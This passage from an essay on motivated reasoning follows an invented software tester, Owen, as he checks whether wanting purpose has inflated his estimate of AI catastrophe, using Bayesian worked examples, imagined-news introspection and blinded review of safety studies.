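Few circles are this uniform, so the effect will usually be smaller. But it is a reason to ask whether a group's members ever disagree in public, and whether any of them formed their opinion before joining. A shared motive is less of a problem if it affects each person separately. If three specialists all want purpose but judge independently, their combined ratio is 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7, or about 4.9, which raises a probability of 5% to about 21%.

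### Noticing the motive in oneself

Owen, the invented software tester, gives catastrophe a 40% chance and has never felt so useful. If he starts to wonder whether he believes in the danger because he likes being needed, he doesn't have to give up the belief. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief should worry people and gives them a reason to investigate further, but doesn't require them to abandon the belief. *Etiological information and diminishing justification* (Silva, 2018) argues that such a discovery can also weaken the justification for a belief. Its example is a theist who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing and becomes slightly less confident that God exists.

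Owen might decide there is a one in three chance that his wish for purpose has inflated his estimate from 10% to 40%, and a two in three chance that the evidence supports 40%. The weighted average is 30%, which is a substantial drop, but he would probably still keep his job.

Owen could examine his motives by imagining that he wakes up to convincing news that the danger has passed, and noticing whether he first feels relief or loss. Loss would suggest that he is attached to his role, but it wouldn't show that he has exaggerated the danger, because people can miss the purpose they had in a real war. If 60% of people who have inflated their estimates would feel loss first, and 40% of people who haven't would too, then feeling loss should raise his probability that he has inflated his own estimate from one in three to 43%. Feeling relief should lower it to 25%. Neither result would settle much,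 especially since he knows which reaction he would prefer to have.

He could learn a little more by imagining three versions of the news:

- his own organisation has made AI safe
- a rival he dislikes has made AI safe
- the arguments were mistaken, and AI was never going to cause a catastrophe

Everyone is equally safe in all three. If the first delights him and the second disappoints him, he probably wants to be the rescuer. If only the third upsets him, he may care more about having been right, or regret the years he spent on the problem. A wish to have been right could make him resist reassuring evidence even if he has no interest in being a hero.

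Testing how a believer in AI catastrophe handles evidence is more useful than introspection, because it doesn't depend on how well he understands his own feelings. He could ask a friend to hide the results of new safety studies, judge the methods, and only then find out whether the results were alarming. If he usually lowers his opinion of the reassuring studies after seeing their results, he has been applying a double standard. The friend should also pick the studies, because the test wouldn't reveal bias in what he chooses to read.

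He could also list everything he came to believe about AI in his first few months among people who worry about it, and mark what he has since rejected. *The Genetic Fallacy* recommends extreme suspicion when someone loses trust in a source but finds that all its ideas still seem right. Owen hasn't lost trust in these people, but if he hasn't changed his mind about anything on the list, he should look for the best criticism of each item. An unchanged list isn't a reason to reject the ideas, since good ones can survive that criticism.

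Owen can use these tests only to judge how far he should trust his own estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and he might pass all of them and still be wrong.

He could also overcorrect. If his old colleagues in payroll laugh at people who want to save the world, he may be tempted to say 5% to show that he isn't one of them. His estimate would then still be based on something he wants, in this case respect.
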